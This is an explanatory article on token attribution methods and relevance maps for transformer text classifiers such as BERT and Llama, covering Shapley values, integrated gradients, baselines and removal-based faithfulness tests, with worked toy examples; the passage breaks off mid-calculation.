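# Token relevance maps for transformer text classifiers

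## How a transformer classifies a text and what a relevance map shows

A token relevance map gives each word or piece of a word in a text a score for how much it contributed to a classifier's output for that text. The classifier might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news articles into topics. Many such classifiers are transformers, neural networks with anything from a hundred million to many billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review was classified as negative. A relevance map partly explains the result, usually by highlighting the text in colour, darker where the score is higher. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf) lists debugging and checks for unfair bias among the uses of these maps.

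Most attribution methods (procedures for computing a relevance map) use quantities from inside the network, so they are hard to understand without knowing roughly how the network gets from a text to a prediction.

### From the text to a class score

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, use a version of BERT that labels the review "It is very slow." as negative. BERT is a transformer from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained it to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained all of its parameters further on labelled examples of a particular task.

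Software first splits the review into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in BERT has 30,000 entries. A common word is one token, and a rarer word is split into pieces. In the example film reviews in *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), "overwhelmed" is split into "over", "wh", "el" and "med". The sentence "It is very slow." becomes five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. BERT adds a special classification token at the start and a separator token at the end, which makes seven.

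Each token then gets a vector from a lookup table, its word embedding, with 768 entries in the smaller of the two BERT models. "Slow" has the same word embedding in every text. The rest of the network turns these vectors into new ones that depend on context, mainly through attention, the operation around which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the original transformer. Three learned matrices convert the vector $x_i$ of each token into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new information for token $i$ is a weighted sum of values:

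$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ point in similar directions. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. The share $a_{ij}$ is called an attention weight. Suppose that for the classification token's query, the scaled dot products are 2 for "slow", 1 for "very" and 0 for the other five tokens, including the classification token itself. Then "slow" gets 49% of the weight, "very" gets 18%, and the rest get about 7% each. The smaller BERT runs twelve of these computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. Each head has its own matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs.

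The layer adds the merged output to the vector that went in, which is a residual connection, and then shifts and rescales the sum so that its entries have a standard mean and spread, which is layer normalisation. A feed-forward layer follows, consisting of two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them, and it has a residual connection and a normalisation of its own:

$$x' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Attention}(x)), \qquad x'' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x' + \mathrm{FFN}(x'))$$

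The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so information passes between tokens only through attention. This happens in all twelve layers, and by the end the vector at the position of "slow" is a mixture of the whole review. Attribution is hard because a relevance map describes the input tokens, so an attribution method has to account for all this mixing.

For classification, Devlin and colleagues multiply the final vector $C$ of the classification token by a matrix $W$ with one row per class. This step is called the classification head. With two classes and 768 entries in $C$, it adds only 1,536 parameters to a model that already has 110 million. The product, $s = CW^{T}$, contains one score, or logit, per class. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If "negative" scores 2.1 and "positive" scores −1.3, the probability of "negative" is about 97%. Adding 1 to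 both scores would leave it at 97%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

A language model such as Llama, from Meta, can classify a text without a classification head. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. If the prompt is "Review: It is very slow. The sentiment of this review is", the prediction is whichever of "negative" and "positive" scores higher as the continuation. In models of this type, each position can attend only to itself and the tokens to its left. Only the last position can draw on the whole text, so the prediction comes from there, and a classification head on a fine-tuned Llama normally sits there too. Bakish and colleagues use both arrangements. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and they use a Llama 3 model that answers multiple-choice questions from the prompt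 alone.

### How word order enters the computation

The attention formula does not depend on a token's position. Without added position information, a BERT-type model would give "slow, not dull" and "dull, not slow" exactly the same class scores. Left-only attention reduces the problem a little because each position attends to a different set of tokens, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) treats this as an implicit dependence on position. Nearly every model also has an explicit positional encoding.

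The simplest kind is a second lookup table, with one learned vector $P_i$ for each position $i$, which the model adds to the word embedding $E_i$ before the first layer:

$$z_i = E_i + P_i$$

BERT does this (it also adds a vector that marks which of two sentences a token belongs to, and that vector is the same for every token when there is only one text). Its table covers 512 positions, so the model has nothing to add to a 513th token. Vaswani and colleagues instead computed the position vectors from sines and cosines:

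$$P_i[2t] = \sin\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2t/D}}\right), \qquad P_i[2t+1] = \cos\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2t/D}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the length of the embedding and $t$ numbers the pairs of entries. The first pair repeats about every six tokens, and the last ones only after tens of thousands. Vaswani and colleagues picked this form because the vector for position $i+k$ is then a fixed linear function of the vector for position $i$, and they guessed that this would make relative distances easy to learn. When they tried learned vectors instead, the results were nearly identical.

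With either kind of added vector, meaning and position share one vector from the start. Queries, keys and values all contain some of both.

Rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, keeps them further apart. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed to leave the embeddings alone and to rotate the queries and keys, by an angle proportional to position. For one pair of entries and a position $p$ the rotation is

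$$R_p = \begin{pmatrix} \cos p\theta & -\sin p\theta \\ \sin p\theta & \cos p\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

Each vector turns by an angle that depends on its absolute position, but the equation on the right shows that the dot product depends on position only through the difference $j-i$. Given the same queries and keys, the dot product for "very" and "slow" is the same at positions 3 and 4 as at positions 103 and 104. Rotation also leaves the length of a vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes. Each pair of entries has its own $\theta$, so some pairs turn quickly from token to token and others barely turn.

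*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* calls RoPE the most common position-encoding strategy, and Llama, Qwen and Gemma all use it. What trained models do with it is less settled. Su and colleagues presented it as useful because it weakens the link between tokens as they get further apart. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) argues that this is probably not the main benefit. It found that Google's Gemma 7B uses the fastest-turning pairs to build attention patterns tied to position, but relies much more on the slowest pairs, which the paper suggests carry meaning. If that is right, one cannot simply equate the part that rotates with the part about position, even in a RoPE model.

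ALiBi (attention with linear biases) does without vectors and rotations altogether. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty from the attention score, in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i-j), \qquad j \le i$$

Each head has a constant slope $m$, fixed before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, and so on down to 1/256. In the steepest head, a token four places back loses 2 points from its score, which cuts its weight to about 14% of its original value before the weights are scaled to sum to one. In the flattest head it loses only 1/64 of a point, which barely changes its weight. Some heads therefore attend mostly to nearby tokens, while others attend across the whole text.

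RoPE and ALiBi both act in every layer, and neither encodes position in the values. BERT has a position vector at the input that could receive a share of the relevance, although most methods ignore it. Llama models have no such vector, so Bakish and colleagues had to define where to assign positional relevance.

### What goes into a map

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a text of $T$ tokens and $c$ for the chosen output, for example the class "negative". A relevance map is then

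$$r(x, f, c) = (r_1, \dots, r_T)$$

with one number per token. Change the text, the model or the output and the map may change.

Chefer and colleagues define their maps for any class $c$, not only the one the model predicted. The same review therefore has one map for "negative" and another for "positive". The two need not be opposites, because a token can raise both class scores at once. Some methods produce nearly the same map whichever class is chosen. Chefer and colleagues reasonably count this against them, since two identical maps cannot explain why one class scored higher than the other.

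The choice of $c$ needs even more care with a prompted language model, where the map also includes the instruction's tokens. In the prompt above, "sentiment" may well get a high relevance for the output "negative" because it makes any label word more likely, regardless of the review. Using the score of "negative" minus the score of "positive" as the output should remove much of this effect.

The relevance map also depends on the attribution method, even when $x$, $f$ and $c$ are fixed. Han and colleagues compare an older method, AttCAT, with their own, Contrast-CAT, on the sentence "It is very slow." Both methods explain the same negative prediction from the same BERT model, but AttCAT fails to pick out "slow", while Contrast-CAT gives it the highest score.

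### From vectors to colours

Many methods produce a number for each entry of a token's vector, which has 768 entries in the smaller BERT, so researchers have to choose how to combine these into one number per token. Han and colleagues add the numbers with their signs. Bakish and colleagues set negative numbers to zero before adding.

Summing only the positive parts can reverse the order of two tokens. Suppose that vectors had only three entries, and that the relevances were (0.6, −0.5, 0.1) for "very" and (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) for "slow". The plain sums are 0.2 and 0.5, so "slow" comes first, but the positive parts sum to 0.7 and 0.5, which puts "very" first. If a method guarantees that the relevances add up to the class score, this holds only for the plain sums.

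The same issue arises when a long word is split into several tokens. To score "overwhelmed", a reader has to combine four token scores, and a sum favours words with many tokens while an average does not.

A token's score can still be negative after aggregation. For the output "negative", a token with a negative score is one that, according to the method, lowered the score for "negative" and so is evidence against that class. A score near zero means the token either had little effect or had several effects that cancelled out.

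The table shows how such scores change when they are prepared for display. Its raw scores are invented, for the output "negative" and the slightly longer review "It is very slow but beautiful." In the third column, the negative scores are gone and the largest score is 1. The last column uses min–max scaling, which rescales the whole range so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1.

| Token | Raw score | Negatives dropped, largest set to 1 | Min–max scaled |
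|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| is | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| very | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| slow | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| but | −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| beautiful | −1.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

In the third column, "beautiful" looks as irrelevant as the full stop, although it was the second-strongest influence on the score. A reader would take this for a plainly negative review. In the last column, the words that had no effect on the score are pink, at almost half strength, and "beautiful" is the palest token in the text. Taking absolute values would be worse in a different way, because "beautiful" would look like strong evidence that the review is negative. Chefer and colleagues similarly object that mixing positive and negative values can make contributions that should have cancelled add up to a high relevance. Their method keeps only positive values, which avoids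 the mixing but hides the counter-evidence.

To make one of their figures easier to read, Han and colleagues highlight only the tokens that score above 0.5. With that threshold, the third column of the table would show only "slow" and the last column would show "very slow", even though both columns come from the same raw scores.

Scaling each text by its own largest score also gives every map a token in full colour, so a text whose highest relevance is 0.02 looks as vivid as one whose highest relevance is 2. One fixed scale for all texts would make the colours comparable, but some maps would be nearly blank. Maps can also omit special tokens. Chefer and colleagues leave out the classification and separator tokens, which is reasonable because nobody wrote them as words, but the reader then can't see any relevance assigned to them. Using two colours, a legend with the raw range and a note on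 omitted tokens would solve most of these problems.

### What follows from a map

If the map for "It is very slow." shows "slow" in deep red, this means at most that "slow" contributed a lot to this model's score for "negative" in this text. It does not show that the model treats "slow" as a bad sign in general. In "a slow, tender film", the same token has the same word embedding but goes through different attention weights, so its relevance may be near zero or below. Establishing a general rule would require evidence from many texts.

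The map also doesn't show whether the prediction is right. The person who wrote "It is very slow." may have meant it as praise, in which case a negative label would be wrong. An attribution method would still produce a map for that label, and it could look as tidy as the map for a correct one.

A relevance map can be wrong even about the one prediction it explains. Han and colleagues consider the Contrast-CAT map correct because "slow" is the word that ought to matter in a negative review. A human reader would see it the same way, and agreement with human readers is called plausibility. But BERT's score may have hardly depended on "slow", in which case the AttCAT map was right. Faithfulness is whether a map reflects what the prediction depends on, and testing it requires changing the text and running the model again.

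## Three meanings of a token's importance

In the review "It is very slow.", the word "slow" can be important to BERT's score for "negative" in three senses. Removing the word might lower the score. A small change to the word's embedding might change the score a lot. Or the word might account for a large share of the score. People use "importance" for all three, and most attribution methods measure only one, so two correctly computed maps of the same prediction can disagree.

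### Removing a token

The most direct method is to take a token out, run the model again and note the change. This is the leave-one-out score:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class score for the whole text and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. A text of $T$ tokens takes $T+1$ runs of the model, so a 200-token review takes 201. That is practical for one review but inconvenient for a million. Anyone who can send texts to the model and see the scores can use this method without access to the network's internals. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the reference for judging faster methods, but describes it as requiring too much computation for routine use on modern models.

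Suppose a classifier gives the following scores for "positive": 0 for an empty text, 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −3 for "not good". For the text "not good", the leave-one-out scores are

$$\mathrm{LOO}_{\text{good}} = -3 - (-0.5) = -2.5, \qquad \mathrm{LOO}_{\text{not}} = -3 - 2 = -5$$

Both numbers are correct. Removing "good" raises the score by 2.5, and removing "not" raises it by 5. But the resulting relevance values, −2.5 and −5, add up to −7.5, while the score is only −3. The strongly negative reading needs both words, so removing either one eliminates it, and leave-one-out attributes the full loss to each.

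Shapley values avoid this double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To apply them to a text, start from an empty text and add the tokens one at a time, noting how much each one changes the score when it arrives. Then do the same for every possible order of arrival. A token's Shapley value is the average of its changes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

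$N$ is the set of all tokens, $v(S)$ is the class score when only the tokens in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly those tokens come before $i$. (The tokens keep their places in the text whatever the order of arrival. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, vary the places too.)

With two words there are only two orders. If "good" arrives first, it changes the score by 2, and "not" then changes it by −5. If "not" arrives first, it changes the score by −0.5, and "good" then changes it by −2.5. So

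$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \frac{2 - 2.5}{2} = -0.25, \qquad \phi_{\text{not}} = \frac{-5 - 0.5}{2} = -2.75$$

These do add up to −3. However, −0.25 is the average of the word's effect when it stands alone, which raises the score, and its effect when it follows "not", which lowers it. It does not match the change in score from any actual edit to the text.

Now suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone brings the score to 3, as do both together. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so the leave-one-out map is blank. Each word's Shapley value is 1.5, the average of its contribution when added first (3) and when added second (0).

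Leave-one-out suits a reader who wants to know which single edit would change the prediction, and the blank map is then correct because no single edit does. But the same map would badly mislead a reader who wants to know what the prediction is based on. This risk is greatest in an audit. If a classifier of job applications relies on an applicant's gender, and both the first name and a pronoun reveal it, leave-one-out can give zero to both.

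Shapley values do better there but have the opposite weakness for "not good", so neither method is better for every text. The Shapley value of "good" is −0.25, which would hardly show as a colour. A reader would conclude that "good" plays almost no part, although removing it changes the score by 2.5.

### Estimating the effect from samples

An exact Shapley calculation scores every subset of a text's $T$ tokens, which takes $2^T$ model runs. Five tokens need 32 runs, and twenty need more than a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about twenty features, roughly the number of tokens in one longish sentence.

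Sampling makes longer texts possible. The simplest way is to draw random orders of arrival instead of going through all of them. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP family that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead draws random subsets of the tokens, runs the model on each reduced text and fits a linear model to the scores:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients $\phi_i$ become the map. If $k$ of the $T$ tokens are present, the reduced text counts in the fit with the weight

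$$\pi(k) = \frac{T-1}{\binom{T}{k}\,k\,(T-k)}$$

In a text of five tokens, this gives a weight of 0.2 to each reduced text with one or four tokens and 0.067 to each with two or three. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, so the linear model must match those two scores exactly. Fitting the model to all $2^T$ subsets with these weights gives coefficients equal to the Shapley values.

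LIME, from 2016, also fits a linear model to reduced texts, but it gives more weight to those that resemble the original. For "not good", the best-fitting coefficients are −0.25 and −2.75, the Shapley values, if the empty text gets the same weight as the full one. They approach −2.5 and −5, the leave-one-out scores, as the empty text's weight approaches zero. So a LIME map can be close to either, depending on a setting that the finished map doesn't show.

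Sampling also adds noise. Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same text with different random subsets give slightly different maps. For methods that sample arrival orders, quadrupling the number of samples only halves the typical error.

### Nudging a token

The gradient measures sensitivity. For each entry of a token's embedding $x_i$, it is the rate at which the class score changes as that entry changes:

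$$\nabla_{x_i} f = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{iD}}\right)$$

The length of this vector can serve as the token's score. One forward and one backward pass produce the gradients for all tokens, however long the text is. The gradient method therefore takes far less computation than removal, but it requires the model's weights and software that can differentiate through the model. It can't be used on a model behind a commercial interface that returns only labels and scores.

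A gradient measures the effect of a small change in the input, such as making a pixel slightly darker. Text has no equivalent change, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "slow" to "fast". A small step away from the embedding of "slow" ends at a point that belongs to no word, so a large gradient need not correspond to any edit a person could make.

Gradients can also be tiny for a token that matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$ its value is 0.993, all of it due to $x$, but its slope is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. Similarly, when a classifier is already highly confident, small changes to the input may barely change its score.

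### Dividing the score

For a linear model, dividing the score is trivial. If $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, then the first input contributes $w_1x_1$ and the second contributes $w_2x_2$. Input times gradient applies the same formula to a network, with the gradient in place of the coefficients:

$$r_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$$

It takes no more computation than the gradient and, like the gradient, understates importance in flat regions. In Sarpong and Commey's example, it would attribute only 0.034 of the 0.993 score to $x$.

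Integrated gradients fix this by looking at the whole climb instead of the place where it ends. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline $x'$, an input that should represent the absence of information, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. They average the gradients along the way and multiply by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

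At any point on the line, the gradients of all tokens, each multiplied by its token's distance, add up to the rate at which the score is changing there. Adding up the rate of change over the whole line gives the total change, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

For $1 - e^{-5x}$ with a baseline of 0, the result is the full 0.993.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding steps if they don't. For a BERT model on sentences from film reviews, Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, measured an average gap between the two of 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055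 with 250.

The toy case shows how the gradient methods relate to the removal methods. Let $g$ and $n$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "good" and "not", and suppose that the score between those points follows

$$f = 2g - 0.5n - 4.5gn$$

where the last term is the part that exists only when both words are present. At $g = n = 1$, input times gradient gives −2.5 and −5, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients from an empty baseline give −0.25 and −2.75, the same as Shapley values. A real network curves in more complicated ways between the two ends, so the agreement will be much looser, but the family resemblance is real. Input times gradient looks only at the neighbourhood of the full text, while integrated gradients also take in what happens when most of the text is missing.

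Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients credit it with the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input one half, because the score stays at 0 unless both inputs change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

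Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides the score. It passes the score backward through the network and splits it at every layer according to fixed rules.

| Method | What a token's number means | Cost for $T$ tokens | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Change in the score when the token goes | $T+1$ forward runs | Scores |
| Shapley values | Average change over all orders of arrival | $2^T$ forward runs | Scores |
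| KernelSHAP | Estimate of the Shapley value | One forward run per sampled text | Scores |
| LIME | Coefficient in a linear model of similar texts | One forward run per sampled text | Scores |
| Gradient | Rate of change near the actual text | One forward run, one backward pass | Gradients |
| Input times gradient | Share of the score, if the model were linear | One forward run, one backward pass | Gradients |
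| Integrated gradients | Share of the difference from a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 forward runs and backward passes | Gradients |
| LRP | Share of the score under the chosen rules | One forward run, one backward pass | Every layer |

### The axioms

Nobody knows the true attributions for a large network, so researchers have tried to choose between methods by listing properties, called axioms, that any good method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because they found that experiments could not distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Three axioms matter most for relevance maps.

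Completeness requires that the attributions add up to the difference between the score for the text and the score for the baseline. The attributions are then in the same unit as the score, so if "superb" gets 1.5 and the difference is 3, "superb" accounts for half of it. Leave-one-out fails this requirement in both toy cases. But completeness is a weak requirement, since a method that assigned the whole difference to the full stop would satisfy it.

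Sensitivity requires that an input get zero if the model's output doesn't depend on it. It also requires that an input get a nonzero value if the text and the baseline differ only in that input and their scores differ. Plain gradients break the second condition. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although changing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1. The blank leave-one-out map for "superb" and "wonderful" doesn't break the second condition, because the text and the empty baseline differ in two words.

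Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. Leave-one-out, exact Shapley values, gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it. LRP does not, because its rules depend on the order of a network's operations.

How much the axioms matter depends on what the map is for. A leave-one-out map doesn't need to satisfy completeness as long as nobody reads its values as shares of the score. The axioms also don't single out one method. In the example with the minimum, Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy all three but divide the score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Shapley values also treat them alike, but average over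 many paths. Sarpong and Commey reasonably point out that such proofs fix the type of method in advance, so they can't show that the method is free of assumptions.

### What stands in for an absent token

All the removal methods need something to represent a missing token, and integrated gradients needs a baseline input to start from. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that one can also interpret input times gradient and LRP as implicitly using a baseline of zero.

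Deleting the token is the obvious choice and needs no artificial vector, but it moves every later token up one place. In "not good", deleting "not" moves "good" from second place to first, so the change in score reflects both the lost word and the shift in position. The remaining text may also be ungrammatical. To avoid the shift, You and colleagues leave the token in place and block attention to it. Integrated gradients can't use deletion because its straight-line path needs a vector at each end.

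Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. They concede that it corresponds to no valid input, but argue that training gives unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) found that replacing tokens with zeros gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to", probably because the model was reacting to inputs unlike any in its training data. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) also suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause when integrated gradients showed no recognisable pattern.

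Zeroing a token's word embedding doesn't necessarily remove the token. In BERT, the position vector remains. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) describes a transformer classifier that averages its output vectors. Zeroing the embeddings wasn't enough to make an empty input produce no classification, so the classifier applies the same mask again to the output vectors before averaging them.

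Padding is another candidate. This is the filler token that software adds to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Enguehard objects that its embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to some meaningful word. The mask token, which BERT learned to treat as a gap during its first training, looks like a better choice. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared the two by feeding a model nothing but mask tokens or nothing but padding:

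| Number of tokens | Output, all mask | Output, all padding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the score itself. The mask token gives such an output for texts of about 25 tokens or more. For a text as short as "It is very slow." it may well be no more neutral than padding.

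Enguehard also found that the choice of baseline affects how well integrated gradients work. One of his tests masks the 20% of tokens that a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. For BERT on film-review sentences, the fall was 0.235 with a padding baseline and 0.345 with a mask baseline. For DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on full-length IMDB reviews, the falls were 0.186 and 0.534, respectively.

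Llama-type models have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models which predict the next token therefore have no baseline that they learned to treat as missing information during training, and that zeros and padding are both unfamiliar inputs to them. Substituting real words may make more sense for these models. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, recommends replacements that fit the context. In its example, "Dave" becomes "Sarah" and "lawyer" becomes "doctor".

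Replacing a token with a real word keeps the text natural, but it changes what the map measures. Replacing "slow" with "fast" measures the effect of writing "slow" instead of "fast", which is probably larger than the effect of writing "slow" instead of nothing in particular. Averaging over many replacements reduces the dependence on a single word. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes drawing replacements to fit the remaining words from drawing them independently of those words. After "It is very", the fitting replacements for "slow" would mostly be adjectives. Independent ones would include "the" and "Tuesday", which brings back the problem of strange inputs. But if the rest of the review makes clear that the writer was bored, most fitting replacements will be negative too, and "slow" will seem to matter little.

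### When two maps disagree

Disagreement between methods is normal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose that a disagreement is informative about the model only if both methods use the same baseline, notion of absence and path. Otherwise, it reflects those choices.

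By that rule, neither method is wrong when leave-one-out gives "good" −2.5 and Shapley gives it −0.25. The same is true of integrated gradients with two different baselines. If the baseline is the text "not" instead of an empty text, "good" gets −2.5 and "not" gets 0, because the input differs from the baseline only by "good". These scores correctly divide the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for "not", rather than for the input and an empty text.

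Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients measure a different kind of importance from ordinary integrated gradients, which can easily be mistaken for an improvement. The method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding while keeping the rest of the text fixed. On BERT and the film-review sentences, masking the top 20% of tokens then lowered the prediction by 0.392, compared with 0.345 for ordinary integrated gradients. Enguehard attributes the gain to keeping the meaning of the sentence intact along the path. But by his equation, a word's total before scaling is the score of the full text minus the score with that word masked, which is its leave-one-out score. Since the method measures the effect of masking, it is not surprising that it does well in a test that masks tokens. With 50 steps per word, it also needs at least fifty times as many runs as masking each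 word once.

Other disagreements are errors. If integrated gradients don't add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the calculation used too few steps. If two KernelSHAP maps of the same text differ, they contain sampling noise. If a map changes when a programmer rewrites the network without changing any of its outputs, the change can't reflect what the prediction depends on. Readers also make an error when they take a zero gradient or a zero leave-one-out score as proof that the model ignored a word.

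You et al. computed the correlation between integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores for BERT and found −0.05 on one collection of film reviews and 0.00 on another. The two methods measure different things, but both relate the same words to the same model output, so one would expect some agreement. Normalization may partly explain the result, because You et al. scaled every map to sum to one, which reverses all the signs in a map whose sum is negative. Even so, it would be premature to attribute correlations near zero to a difference in meaning without checking whether the tokens that integrated gradients pick out affect BERT's prediction at all.

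## Testing a map by removing the tokens it highlights

The usual way to test a map is to remove the tokens it ranks highest, run the classifier again and measure how far the score falls. Zhao and Aletras (2023) note in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* that most quantitative tests of faithfulness change the input in this way.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

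Suppose that most negative reviews in a classifier's training data came from a website that prints "runtime" above every review, while the positive ones came from elsewhere. The classifier could then learn to treat "runtime" as a sign of a negative review. Such a classifier would predict "negative" for the text "Runtime 94 minutes. It is very slow." mostly because of "runtime". A person asked to mark the evidence for that label would mark "slow", not "runtime".

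A map that highlights "slow" is then plausible but unfaithful, and it would hide the fault in the developers' data. A map that highlights "runtime" looks like a malfunction, but it is faithful and more useful because it helps the developers find that fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to distinguish clearly between criteria for explanations and to focus on faithfulness. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since it may be unrealistic to expect any explanation to meet a yes-or-no standard. In practice, this means asking whether one map is more faithful than another, or than a random one.

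A map that seems to reveal a flaw in a model also needs testing. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied BERT models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture of a cookie theft. One of these models fills in a masked word after "Patient has diagnosis". Integrated gradients gave "reach", "cookies" and "something" some of the highest average scores for dementia. But masking the top 5% of tokens lowered the probability of dementia by only 0.008 on average, and masking the top 50% raised it by 0.032. So there is little reason to think that the model relies on those words, or to conclude from the map that it learned the picture instead of the disease.

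### The argument for removal

The case for judging a map by removal goes like this:

1. A high score for "slow" means that "slow" contributed a lot to the classifier's output for this text.
2. If a token contributed a lot, the output depends on it, so the output should change when the token is gone.
3. Anyone who can run the classifier can remove tokens and observe the change, without knowing the true reasons for the prediction or what a person would have marked.
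4. Removing a token takes away its contribution and otherwise leaves the classifier working as before.
5. Therefore, if removing the highlighted tokens changes the output more than removing other tokens does, the map is to that extent faithful.

Removing a token that contributed to the score doesn't always change the score. In the earlier example, removing only "superb" or only "wonderful" changes nothing. Removing several tokens one after another mostly solves this, because the score falls once both words are gone. A leave-one-out map can therefore fail a removal test, since it may rank both words below the full stop.

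The assumption that the classifier otherwise works as before is much harder to defend, and most of the objections to removal tests concern it.

### Turning removals into a score

A deletion curve plots the classifier's output as tokens are removed in an order set by the map. The output should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first (MoRF) and stay high for as long as possible when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF).

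The table gives invented probabilities of "negative" for "It is very slow." Map A ranks the tokens in the order "slow", "very", "is", "It", then the full stop. Map B ranks them in the order "is", "It", "very", "slow", then the full stop.

| Tokens removed | Map A, MoRF | Map B, MoRF | Map A, LeRF | Map B, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
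| 2 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, condenses a curve into one number. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, credit it to a 2016 paper by Samek and colleagues. It is the average fall in probability over the $K$ removal steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[p(x) - p(x_{\setminus k})\big]$$

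where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the text without the first $k$ tokens in the map's order. For Map A under MoRF,

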